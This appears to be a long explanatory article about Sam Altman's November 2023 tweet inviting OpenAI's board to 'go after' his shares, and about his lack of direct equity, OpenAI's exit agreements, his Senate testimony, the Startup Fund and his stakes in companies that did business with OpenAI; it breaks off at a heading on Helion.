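# Sam Altman's "full value of my shares" tweet and his financial ties to OpenAI

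## What did Altman tweet, and what was happening at the time?

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired Sam Altman as chief executive. That evening, Altman posted on X (formerly Twitter): "if i start going off, the openai board should go after me for the ...". LatestLY (2023), an Indian news site, embedded the post.

"Going off" is slang for an angry outburst, and to "go after" someone for a sum of money is to try to get it from them, in court if necessary. Read literally, the tweet invited the board to punish any outburst by taking Altman's stake in OpenAI. He held no shares in his own name, so the penalty would have cost him nothing. His mention of shares is easier to understand if you know that both OpenAI and what its staff called shares were unusual in 2023.

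### Who controlled OpenAI, and who had money in it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that March OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm that could take investors' money and offer employees "startup-like equity". The new arm was a "capped-profit" company, which limited how much investors and employees could make and left anything above the cap to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times the money they put in.

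The nonprofit's board kept control. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its charter, which sets out its mission, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The paperwork opened with large purple boxes to draw attention to this condition.

By 2023 the structure had more layers. Employees and investors owned a holding company, which owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the business that ran ChatGPT. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, owned a minority of that business. The nonprofit governed all of it. Fortune (2023), which had seen a late-2022 map of the corporate structure, reported that the nonprofit had full governance rights over the holding company. The people with the most money at stake therefore had no vote on who ran OpenAI, and Microsoft had no seat on the board.

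That board had six members, which was small for a company of OpenAI's size, as the BBC noted in *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. Three were executives: Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

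A board seat does not seem to have stopped Altman, by itself, from owning part of the company. The rule OpenAI published in 2019 let a minority of directors hold stakes at any one time, and it kept those directors from voting where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, as in decisions about payouts. Fortune reported that no director could hold a stake, but the 2019 rule seems more reliable. When OpenAI (2023) announced the firing, it wrote only that the *independent* directors held no equity, a qualification that would make little sense if the ban had covered everyone.

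### What employees held

Equity is an ownership stake in a company, usually held as shares. Startups often pay staff partly in equity because it costs little cash and may become very valuable. OpenAI instead gave its employees profit participation units (PPUs). As Raines explains in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, a PPU is a claim on a percentage of future profits. It does not make the holder a part-owner of the company. Employees who kept their units would get nothing if OpenAI never made a profit, but the units still had a price because investors who expected profits were willing to buy them.

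PPUs vested over four years, meaning that a quarter of them became the employee's to keep each year. Someone who received units worth $1 million and resigned after two years would normally keep $500,000 worth and lose the rest. For many employees, vested units they had not yet sold could be a large part of their total earnings from OpenAI.

PPUs did not trade on any exchange, so staff sold them through tender offers, in which investors offer to buy from employees at a set price. Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, reported on one such sale, which had begun alongside OpenAI's talks to raise billions from Microsoft. In November 2023, employees were about to get another chance to sell. Kombo (2023), in *Fired Sam Altman Issues a Veiled Threat to OpenAI’s Board*, put the valuation under discussion for that sale at $86 billion. This was roughly triple the $29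 billion at which investors had valued the company seven months earlier, according to Robison (2023) in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*.

Reporters routinely called these units "shares", as Altman did in his tweet. That arrangement ended when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and OpenAI's *Our structure* now describes a company in which every holder has the same kind of ordinary stock.

### The ouster

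The board voted on 16 November to fire Altman and make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Most of the details that follow come from Brockman's account, quoted by LatestLY. Sutskever texted Altman that evening and asked to talk at noon on Friday. Altman, who was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix, joined a video call at about noon Pacific time and found the whole board there except Brockman. Sutskever told him he was fired and that the news would be public very soon. Brockman then learned that he had lost his board seat but would keep his job. Murati had known since the night before, while the rest of the management team found out only after the decision and Microsoft had a few minutes' warning.

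OpenAI gave one reason in its public statement, writing that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job. It gave no examples. Within hours, Brockman resigned in a note to staff that he also posted on X: "Based on today's news, I quit".

Over the weekend investors and executives pressed the directors to take Altman back. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that at one meeting Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and threatened to quit if they did neither. On 19 November the board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. The next day Microsoft announced that it would employ Altman and Brockman in a new AI research team, and OpenAI staff circulated a letter threatening to leave unless the board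 resigned. Of the company's 770 employees, 745 signed, including Sutskever, who had told Altman on Friday that he was fired. Sutskever also apologised publicly for his part in the firing.

Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November, five days after the call. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to stay, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained his seat as part of the deal. Many of the people who signed the letter were no doubt loyal to Altman, but they also had a financial stake in the outcome. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the firing had put the $86 billion share sale at risk, and later that the sale would go ahead. We can't tell from the number of signatures how much each motive counted.

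The reasons for the firing remain in dispute. That day, the journalist Kara Swisher attributed it to a split between the profit-minded and nonprofit-minded camps at OpenAI. Toner (2023), announcing her resignation from the board at the end of the month, denied that the directors had wanted to slow the company's work and said the decision was about their ability to supervise the company. Later reporting fits her account better than Swisher's. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos in which Sutskever and others at OpenAI accused Altman of deception and manipulation. But an outside law firm that reviewed the episode concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

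### Altman's posts that weekend

Altman's first post after the firing was a farewell. "i loved my time at openai," he wrote. "it was transformative for me personally, and hopefully the world a little bit". He promised to say more later about what came next. Tributes followed through the day, including from Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who called Altman a hero.

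After Brockman published his account of the video call, Altman posted again. Zafar reproduces the whole message, which opens with "i love you all", in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Wants Board To ‘Go After His Shares’*. Altman wrote that the day had been weird and "sorta like reading your own eulogy while you're still alive". He told his followers to let their friends know how highly they thought of them. His next tweet was the one about his shares.

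Altman posted the tweet on the night of Friday, 17 November 2023, San Francisco time, though embedded copies are dated 18 November and Indian outlets wrote that he posted it on Saturday. OrissaPOST's *OpenAI board will go after my shares if I go off* (2023), a story from the Indian news agency IANS, is timestamped 12:57 pm on 18 November in India, which was 11:27 pm on the 17th in San Francisco. LatestLY published nearly the same text at 12:09 pm in India, or 10:39 pm in San Francisco. Both stories quote a reply to the tweet, so he must have posted it at least a few minutes before 10:39 pm.

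The earliest possible time is less certain. The embedded copies are dated 18 November, probably in Universal Time, which would put Altman's post after 4 pm on 17 November in San Francisco. Brockman's resignation, his account of the call and the "eulogy" post all came first, so the best estimate is well into the evening.

In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that after the firing, Altman went back to his house in San Francisco and brought in several people to help plan his return. One was Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, who encouraged him to engage on social media. Lehane gave that advice after the noon call, but the exact time is unclear. Altman had started the day in Las Vegas and posted the tweet before 10:39 pm, so the advice may have come too late to affect it, and crediting Lehane with the line about shares would be a guess.

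In the last of the weekend's well-known posts, on Sunday 19 November, Altman shared a photo of himself in OpenAI's office with a guest badge and the caption "First and last time I ever wear one of these," as Mollman (2023) recounts in *Sam Altman hints at OpenAI boardroom drama in blog post*. He was there to negotiate his return, and the caption would have been true whether he was reinstated or never entered the building again.

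## Why was it a joke, and how was it misread?

The joke depends on a penalty that other departing executives can face. They often still own a large stake in the company, and some contracts let the company take that stake back if they attack it in public. An executive with $50 million in shares could lose all of it by speaking out. Altman had no shares, so the "full value" in his tweet was zero.

In the tweet, Altman mocked the directors by offering them a punishment they could not carry out. He also hinted that he had things to say about them, and that the usual way of keeping a former executive quiet would not work on him. This was partly a bluff, because the board could still have sued him for defamation or for leaking trade secrets. Within two days he was also negotiating to get his job back, so he had good reason to be careful.

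Altman does not seem to have explained the tweet since, so this reading is an inference from what he owned. The best support for it comes from a conference five months earlier, in June. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman told the audience he had no stake in OpenAI, apart from an "immaterial" interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, and that he had wondered about taking a single share "so I never have to answer this question again". He knew that people found his lack of shares odd and had already joked about it in public, so he is very unlikely to have forgotten about it on the night he lost his job.

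### How reporters and readers took it

Reporters who covered the firing could easily have found out that Altman had no shares. John Gruber mentioned it that same day on his technology blog, Daring Fireball, in *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023). He was explaining that OpenAI's board had the power to fire Altman, whereas Meta can't fire Mark Zuckerberg.

Kara Swisher came closest to explaining the joke at the time. "He has almost no shares, I believe," she wrote, in a comment quoted in Slashdot's roundup that weekend, *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI*. Slashdot's editors took her to be wondering whether Altman was trolling the company. Her "almost" was accurate, given his Y Combinator interest, but she did not explain why he would offer up shares he barely had.

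Other outlets missed the joke in different ways. The Indian news agency IANS reworded the tweet. In the version OrissaPOST ran, Altman had "started spilling the beans" and was warning that if he revealed the company's secrets, the board "will go after him" for the value of his shares. Altman had revealed nothing, and the angry outburst he wrote about need not involve secrets. More importantly, IANS changed "should" to "will", which turned Altman's permission for the board to punish him into a prediction that it would. Readers of the story would think Altman was afraid of losing a fortune. The story quoted the tweet correctly further down, but the headline used the altered version.

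Kombo, writing for the Kenyan site Techweez, called the tweet a "veiled threat" and found it "hard to decipher". In the same paragraph he explained that Altman did not directly own any shares, but he didn't use that fact to make sense of the tweet. He was partly right, since hinting that you could say damaging things about someone is a mild threat. But the threat was in what Altman might say, and he mentioned the shares to show how little the board could do about it.

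Zafar, at the technology site Wccftech, took the tweet at face value. He fairly paraphrased it, telling readers that if Altman acted out against the decision, the company should go after him for the full value of his stock. But he did not mention that Altman had no stock of his own, so readers would have thought that Altman had a valuable stake and was promising to behave.

These mistakes are understandable because founders of technology companies usually own a lot of stock, and readers couldn't tell from the tweet that Altman did not. IANS also quoted a follower on X who replied, "This is a better cliffhanger than any show I've ever watched". That person had picked up the hint of untold secrets but gave no sign of seeing the joke about shares. We can't tell from one reply how most people read the tweet.

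### The exit agreements that put real equity at risk

Six months later, it emerged that OpenAI had been threatening its own departing employees with much the same penalty. On 17 May 2024, Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), the first of Kelsey Piper's two stories about the papers OpenAI gave people who resigned. Piper reported that the papers barred former employees from ever criticising the company. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

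A set of these papers from 2024 is public, with the employee's name removed. In the covering letter, OpenAI (2024) told the employee to sign "a release of claims agreement within 60 days" in order to keep any vested units. The letter traced this requirement to the agreements under which the employee had first received the units. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue. The one attached to this letter went a good deal further:

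- The employee kept the units that had already vested, and got nothing else in return for signing.
- The employee gave up the right to sue over almost anything that had happened so far, including discrimination, unpaid bonuses and retaliation for whistleblowing.
- The employee had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family.
- The employee could not make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements meant to harm OpenAI's reputation. This covered statements about its officers, directors and investors as well as the company, and it had no end date.
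- If OpenAI could show that the employee had broken the agreement, it could recover the equity, plus its legal costs.

Exceptions covered rights that an employee cannot legally sign away, such as giving information to a government agency. But an ordinary critical post on social media could have put the employee's units at risk.

In its second story, on 22 May, Vox described two cases in which OpenAI gave people a week to sign rather than 60 days. One of them asked for two more weeks and got an email warning that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". When another former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI said he could keep his units but threatened instead to shut him out of future tender offers. Because employees had no other regular way to sell, he might have been left with units worth millions on paper that he couldn't turn into money. OpenAI could have done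 this and still truthfully said that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

Most people signed, including the researcher Jacob Hilton, who had left about a year before the story broke. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying he had signed "for no other reason" than to avoid losing his equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it got close to building AI as capable as people, and he said publicly that he had given up what would probably have become a huge sum of money to leave without signing.

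OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told her that this was a change in policy as they understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was a change, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Five days later OpenAI told Vox that it was dropping the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It was also releasing former employees from the non-disparagement promises they had already made, unless OpenAI had agreed not to criticise them in return. Gizmodo cited a Bloomberg report that this would free most past employees. OpenAI also repeated that it would never take away vested equity, even from people who had not signed. If it kept its word, Kokotajlo did not lose his units.

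OpenAI made no such firm promise about tender offers. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they went on to work, and that the company did not expect this to change. That leaves open what would happen to someone who stayed out of the industry and criticised OpenAI.

In November 2023, Altman was in some ways freer to attack OpenAI than its former employees were, because they had equity to lose and many had signed agreements not to criticize the company, which they were not allowed to disclose.

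### Did Altman know about the clauses?

The day after Piper's first story, Altman apologised on X. He confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote that OpenAI had never used it. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

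The documents that Vox published on 22 May make this hard to accept. On 10 April 2023, seven months before the tweet, Altman signed the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled employees' equity. All three signatures on the signature page were his. Under these documents, former employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The company also had "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it fired. If Altman had owned units when the board fired him, OpenAI could have tried to cancel them under a document he had signed.

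Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the clauses, because chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared. But this one set the terms on which his employees held what was often most of their pay, and a provision for taking back vested equity is hard to overlook. The employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, Kwon replied with an apology but did not directly answer.

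Altman's signature is better evidence that he knew about the threat to equity than that he knew about the ban on criticism. The ban was in the release that employees received when they left, which Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, signed the covering letter. So Altman could have known that departing staff had to sign a release or lose their units, without knowing that the release banned them from criticizing the company for life. But his apology was specifically about the provision for cancelling equity, which he did sign.

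The most direct accusation comes from Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who, with 11 other former employees, asked in April 2025 to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a declaration in which Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the agreements and how involved he was in them. According to Futurism, Markov was referring to a company-wide meeting at which Altman denied knowing about the clause, shortly before Vox published the documents with Altman's signature.

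Markov had moved to Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, which is a reason for some caution about his accusation. But he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on the accusation. The judge refused to accept the brief because it did not help with the legal questions, and so did not decide whether Markov was right.

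### Does the tweet add anything?

The tweet is easy to misread as a slip. Altman joked in November 2023 about OpenAI going after a critic's shares, and OpenAI turned out to have contracts, including a release, that let it recover equity from former employees who criticised it. He could have had those contracts in mind, because the provision dated from 2019 and he had signed the holding company's documents in April 2023.

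Altman's main accusers do not seem to have used this argument. Piper relied on the signed documents. Markov relied on those and on what Altman had told staff, according to Goldman's and Futurism's descriptions of his declaration. Piper and Markov were probably right to leave the tweet out, because Altman could have written it without knowing anything about OpenAI's exit papers. The joke depends only on the general idea that a company can punish a former executive through his shares. Clawback is a familiar idea in executive contracts, and Altman would certainly have come across it when he ran a startup incubator.

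A general knowledge of startups might not have led Altman to expect OpenAI's terms, since Benton-Hayes thought it unusual to threaten equity that people had already earned. But this matters less because the tweet is vague. Altman did not mention vesting, a release or a deadline, and to "go after" someone for the value of their shares sounds at least as much like suing for damages as like cancelling units. The tweet also poorly describes OpenAI's main threat, which was that employees who failed to sign within 60 days stood to lose their units even if they never criticized the company.

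The secrecy of the agreements could count slightly in Altman's favour. If he knew that OpenAI was hiding these terms, he had some reason not to joke about them publicly on X. But almost nobody outside the company would have caught the reference, so he may not have seen any risk in it. Altman was about as likely to post the tweet whether or not he knew about the clauses, so it is very weak evidence of what he knew. His signature from April 2023 is much stronger.

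## Did Altman own any part of OpenAI?

There is no good evidence that Altman has ever owned OpenAI shares or profit units in his own name. He has a small indirect interest in the company through a fund at Y Combinator. Until 2024 he was also the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that carried OpenAI's name but invested in other companies.

Altman's lack of direct equity dates from 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit arm and he took no stake in it, according to a Semafor report summarised in the Sherbrooke Record's *Sam Altman didn't take any equity in OpenAI, report says* (2023). Robison's *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (2023) explains that Altman sat on the nonprofit's board and went without a stake to help keep a majority of the directors independent of the company. OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to hold stakes. This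 rule did not require Altman himself to go without one, but it meant that no more than two directors on the six-member board of November 2023 could have held equity at once.

### What he told the Senate

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee about regulating AI. Senator John Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to enforce AI rules himself, and Altman said he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked, "You make a lot of money, do you?" The U.S. Senate's transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, gives Altman's answer as "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." When Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, Altman replied, "I'm doing this because I love it."

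He was right that his pay was low, at least by the standards of technology executives. Fortune (2025) put his OpenAI salary at $76,001, up from $73,546 in 2022.

Altman also held no PPUs, according to OpenAI spokesperson Steve Sharpe, quoted by Massa (2024). Altman's remark about equity had left this open because PPUs were not ownership stakes. An employee with millions of dollars' worth of them could have told a senator "I have no equity" and been technically correct.

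Five weeks after the hearing, at the June conference where he joked about taking a single share, Altman said he didn't need equity because he had "enough money". He added that he still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job, such as having an impact and being in the room for interesting conversations. His remark about money is slightly at odds with the "No" he had given Kennedy, although Kennedy may have been asking only about his pay from OpenAI.

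### The interest through Y Combinator

At the same conference, Altman mentioned the "immaterial" interest he had through Y Combinator. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed it under oath in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Altman is a limited partner in a Y Combinator fund that has a stake in OpenAI. A limited partner has a share of a fund but does not run it. If OpenAI becomes more valuable, so does Altman's share of the fund. But he doesn't own the OpenAI shares himself, and a limited partner ordinarily can't sell or vote the shares that a fund holds.

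The size of his interest does not seem to be public. The nearest figure comes from Gruber (2026), who heard from one unnamed source that Y Combinator owned about 0.6% of OpenAI. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth a little over $5 billion. Only part of it would belong to Altman. If his part were 1%, for example, it would be worth about $51 million.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who had testified beside Altman at the Senate hearing, wrote in December 2023 that Altman's interest "may well be worth tens of millions of dollars". Investors at the time valued OpenAI at about a tenth of what they did in 2026, so if Marcus was right, the same interest could have grown to hundreds of millions, minus any dilution of the fund's stake in later funding rounds. Marcus did not explain his figure in the passage Gruber quotes, so it is best treated as a guess.

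Altman seems to have had a second indirect interest, through a fund connected to the venture capital firm Sequoia. Fortune, drawing on a TechCrunch report, wrote in 2025 that he had "at one point" owned a "quite insignificant" stake through the fund, and that an OpenAI spokesperson put it at less than a fraction of a percent. It is unclear whether the spokesperson meant a percentage of OpenAI or of the fund.

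Fortune described this as a Sequoia-backed fund "associated with Y Combinator", which probably conflates two separate interests. Altman no longer had the Sequoia interest by 2025, and has apparently sold it. He still had the Y Combinator interest when he testified in 2026, so the two were almost certainly different. It is also unclear whether he held the Sequoia interest when he spoke to Kennedy.

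### Was "no equity" an honest answer?

Marcus called it "only half the truth". He accepted that, as far as he knew, Altman had no direct equity, but thought Altman should have disclosed his interest through Y Combinator. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed the same point at the trial. According to the website AIChief, Altman agreed that he had not mentioned the fund to the Senate, and said people understood what it meant to be "a passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy was "a very sophisticated investor".

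Altman has a reasonable defence. People who invest in a venture fund don't usually say they own equity in each company it backs, and some may not know what all those companies are. He also publicly disclosed the interest five weeks after the hearing. Marcus wrote in December that he had found out about it by "poking around", but Robison had already reported it in June.

But Altman knew that this fund had a stake in OpenAI, since he had run Y Combinator and was running OpenAI. Kennedy had asked about money, not equity, and Altman brought up his lack of equity to show that he wasn't doing the job to get rich. Most people listening would have concluded that he would gain nothing if OpenAI became more valuable, which was not quite true.

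His answer was therefore accurate about direct equity but incomplete about his financial interests, and he could have fixed that with one more sentence about Y Combinator. The omission was somewhat misleading, though how much depends on the value of his indirect interest, which nobody has published. A few million dollars would hardly help explain why a rich man ran OpenAI, but hundreds of millions would be harder to justify leaving out.

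### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI launched the Startup Fund in late 2021 to invest in young AI companies. By May 2023 it had $175 million in commitments and had invested in companies including the video editor Descript and the legal tool Harvey. The money came from outside partners such as Microsoft. OpenAI itself was not an investor, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Removes Sam Altman's Ownership Of Its Startup Fund*.

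Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) reported that Altman owned the fund and that, despite its name, neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit did. Federal securities filings listed him as the owner, with more than 75%. OpenAI told Axios that it had wanted to start quickly, that the easiest way was to "put it in Sam's name", and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. By then it had lasted more than two years.

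OpenAI also said that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. Sharpe told Massa that Altman had not invested his own money and would not profit from the fund's gains. This is possible even though Altman owned over three quarters of the fund. In a venture fund, the limited partners supply most of the money, while the general partner chooses the investments and usually keeps a share of the profits, often about a fifth. Altman could have held the general partner's position on paper while giving up that share, much as a trustee legally owns property for someone else's benefit.

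No evidence has emerged that the fund ever paid Altman anything. However, OpenAI does not seem to have published the agreements that would show who was entitled to the general partner's share, so the support for its account comes mostly from its own statements.

Legal ownership gave Altman control of the fund, even without any profit. It stayed in his name after the board fired him, so on the night of his tweet he had no OpenAI shares but legally owned a $175 million fund with OpenAI's name on it. Axios asked whether he could have kept the fund if he had not returned, and whether any contract would have stopped him. OpenAI did not answer the question about a contract. It said only that it might need to change its governance and that choosing a new board came first.

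OpenAI ended the arrangement in the spring of 2024. Altman stopped being a general partner, and control passed to Ian Hathaway, who had been a partner in the fund since 2021. In a statement quoted by Quartz, OpenAI repeated that the original arrangement had involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam".

Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman, complained that he had not told the board he owned the fund. She also accused him more broadly of making the directors' job very difficult for years by "withholding information" and sometimes "outright lying to the board" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

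Testimony from Musk's lawsuit supports Toner's account of the fund. According to the website Rude Vulture, the director Adam D'Angelo went to a gathering where entrepreneurs and investors asked him about possible conflicts of interest. He then asked the other directors how the fund worked. A witness testified that the directors learned from this exchange that Altman owned it. Rude Vulture is not a strong source, but its account quotes a deposition and fits what Toner said.

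Altman's ownership was disclosed in public securities filings, but directors should not have to search those to learn that their chief executive owns a fund bearing the company's name. If he had no financial interest in it, he had little to lose by telling them, and they could have checked the terms themselves. Toner's complaint is fair even if OpenAI's account of the money is true.

The fund held stakes in other companies, so owning it did not give Altman equity in OpenAI or make his Senate testimony false.

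### The reports of a 7% stake

In September 2024, OpenAI was raising $6.5 billion and considering restructuring to become more like an ordinary company. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was also considering giving Altman a 7% stake. At the $150 billion valuation under discussion, the stake would have been worth $10.5 billion.

At a staff meeting the next day, Altman said there were no plans to give him a "giant equity stake", according to an anonymous employee's account to CNBC, relayed in *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He reportedly added, "There are no current plans here." The board's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the directors had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would be good for the company and its mission, but had not discussed specific figures or made any decision.

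These statements are mostly compatible, since a board can discuss an idea without having a plan, and Altman's denial did not rule out a later grant. The conflict is over the 7% figure. If Taylor was right, it did not come from the board's discussions, though it could have come from investors or advisers.

Investors had reasons to want Altman to own part of the company. Chief executives who hold equity gain or lose money as the company's value changes, so investors can expect them to care about that value. Andy Harrison, head of the venture capital firm S32, said that people would typically worry about a chief executive without this "aligned interest" (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024, *Why investors want startup founders to own equity*). Altman and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, both told staff that investors were concerned about his lack of equity.

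A 7% stake would not have been unusual for a founder. The pay consultant Jody Thelander put the median at around 6.5% for male founders who had raised more than $90 million. Mark Zuckerberg owned 28.2% of Facebook when it filed to go public. The timing was strange, however, because most founders receive their shares when the company is worth almost nothing, and Altman's would already have been worth billions when he received them.

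The investors' argument is weaker for OpenAI than for most companies, because its nonprofit was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit. Its chief executive might have to delay a product or turn down a deal for safety reasons, even if this made the company less valuable. With $10.5 billion in shares, he would have a strong personal reason to avoid such decisions. Tracy Barba, who studies the ethics of venture capital at Santa Clara University, warned that investors and executives might start to put financial returns ahead of the long-term effects on society.

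A source told Goldman and her colleagues that investors were "pushing hard" and that Altman was resisting. According to the source, he said that anyone who didn't understand his motivation for building helpful AI shouldn't be investing. A former employee guessed instead that Altman would let the new structure settle and then wait for the board and shareholders to make him an offer.

### What the 2025 restructuring gave him

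Altman received no equity when OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman to Receive No Stake in OpenAI’s New Structure* (2025). OpenAI published figures showing that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47%. These figures alone don't show whether Altman had a stake, because he is an employee and any shares of his would have been part of the 47%. But seven months later, The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) also reported that he held no direct equity.

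The restructuring may still have helped Altman indirectly, even without giving him any shares. If the old cap on investors' returns applied to Y Combinator's stake, it no longer applies, and his interest in the fund could grow without limit.

### The record in 2026

At the trial in May 2026, Altman testified that he had given OpenAI's nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, and had given early employees "a multiple of that" in what Bloomberg described as equity interests he held. Bloomberg did not name the company or companies involved, but they are unlikely to have included OpenAI, which was purely a nonprofit in its early days and had no shares to give. Interests connected to Y Combinator, which Altman was running at the time, are a plausible guess.

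The trial also showed how much Altman had passed up. In a letter to him that month, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a Reuters report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had disclosed a stake worth nearly $30 billion. That would be about 3.5% of the company at a valuation of $852 billion, and nearly six times Gruber's figure for Y Combinator's entire stake. If Brockman already held a stake in November 2023, when he quit on the same night, posting Altman's tweet himself would have put a fortune at risk. The 7% stake that Altman said was not planned for him would have been worth almost $60 billion by 2026, before accounting for dilution from shares OpenAI had since issued.

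Altman now says he should have taken the stock. In an interview that Vanity Fair published in October 2026, he confirmed that he had no direct equity, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called going without equity a mistake, because most people don't think about the world that way. He said it had become a "big trust-destroying thing".

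In 2023 he had offered the same fact to the Senate as a reason to believe he meant well, but it could have the opposite effect. People who hear that someone runs one of the world's most valuable companies for $76,001 a year tend to look for a hidden reason, and if they find even a small interest that he didn't mention, they may suspect there are others. If Altman had owned ordinary shares from the start, people would have had no need to look for a hidden reason. His regret is also convenient because it would make a future grant of stock easier to defend, though he did not ask for one in the remarks Dina quotes.

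Altman told Vanity Fair that money used to motivate him a great deal, but that there was no more "stuff" he wanted. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power instead, he replied that this "would be closer to true", then said that he did it to leave a mark and because it was the most interesting job in the world. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator and mentored Altman, had given the New York Times two explanations in March 2023 for why Altman would work on something that wouldn't make him richer: he probably had enough money already, and "he likes power".

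## Could Altman profit from OpenAI's decisions without owning shares?

Yes, Altman could profit through his investments in many other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. When OpenAI signs a large contract with a startup, the startup can expect more revenue, and investors may pay more for its shares because it has a famous customer. Any stake Altman owns in the startup would then be worth more.

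If OpenAI signs a contract with a company Altman has invested in, his gain depends on the size of his stake and on how much the contract raises the company's value. If he owned a tenth of a startup worth $100 million and the contract doubled its value, he would gain $10 million. If he held $10 million of shares in a much larger company and the contract raised its value by only 1%, he would gain $100,000.

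Altman's lack of direct equity in OpenAI makes this kind of conflict worse. If he owned 7% of the company, he would bear roughly 7 cents of every dollar it overpaid a supplier he had invested in. With only his small interest through Y Combinator, he would bear almost none of that cost and still keep his share of the supplier's gain.

The Wall Street Journal reported on his portfolio in June 2024, but the clearest figures came out two years later, in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

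### The nine companies

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, sued Altman in 2024 over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business. When Altman testified on 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, with their values on 31 December 2025. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), these were the largest:

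- Helion Energy, which is trying to build a nuclear fusion power plant: $1.7 billion
- Stripe, which processes payments: $633 million
- Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs: $258 million

Together they come to about $2.6 billion. The list also included the chipmaker Cerebras, the staff-management software company Lattice, the device maker Humane, a company called Software Applications, the drug developer Formation Bio, and Reddit, whose shares Altman had already sold. Forbes put his fortune at $4 billion, so his Helion stake would be about two-fifths of it.

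These figures show what Altman's stakes were worth, not what he gained through OpenAI. Stripe, for example, has a huge number of other customers, so its value probably depends very little on OpenAI.

The list also left out companies that OpenAI had only talked to. GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman approached the rocket maker Stoke Space in the summer of 2025 about working with OpenAI on data centres in space. He has invested in Stoke through his family office.

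### Helion

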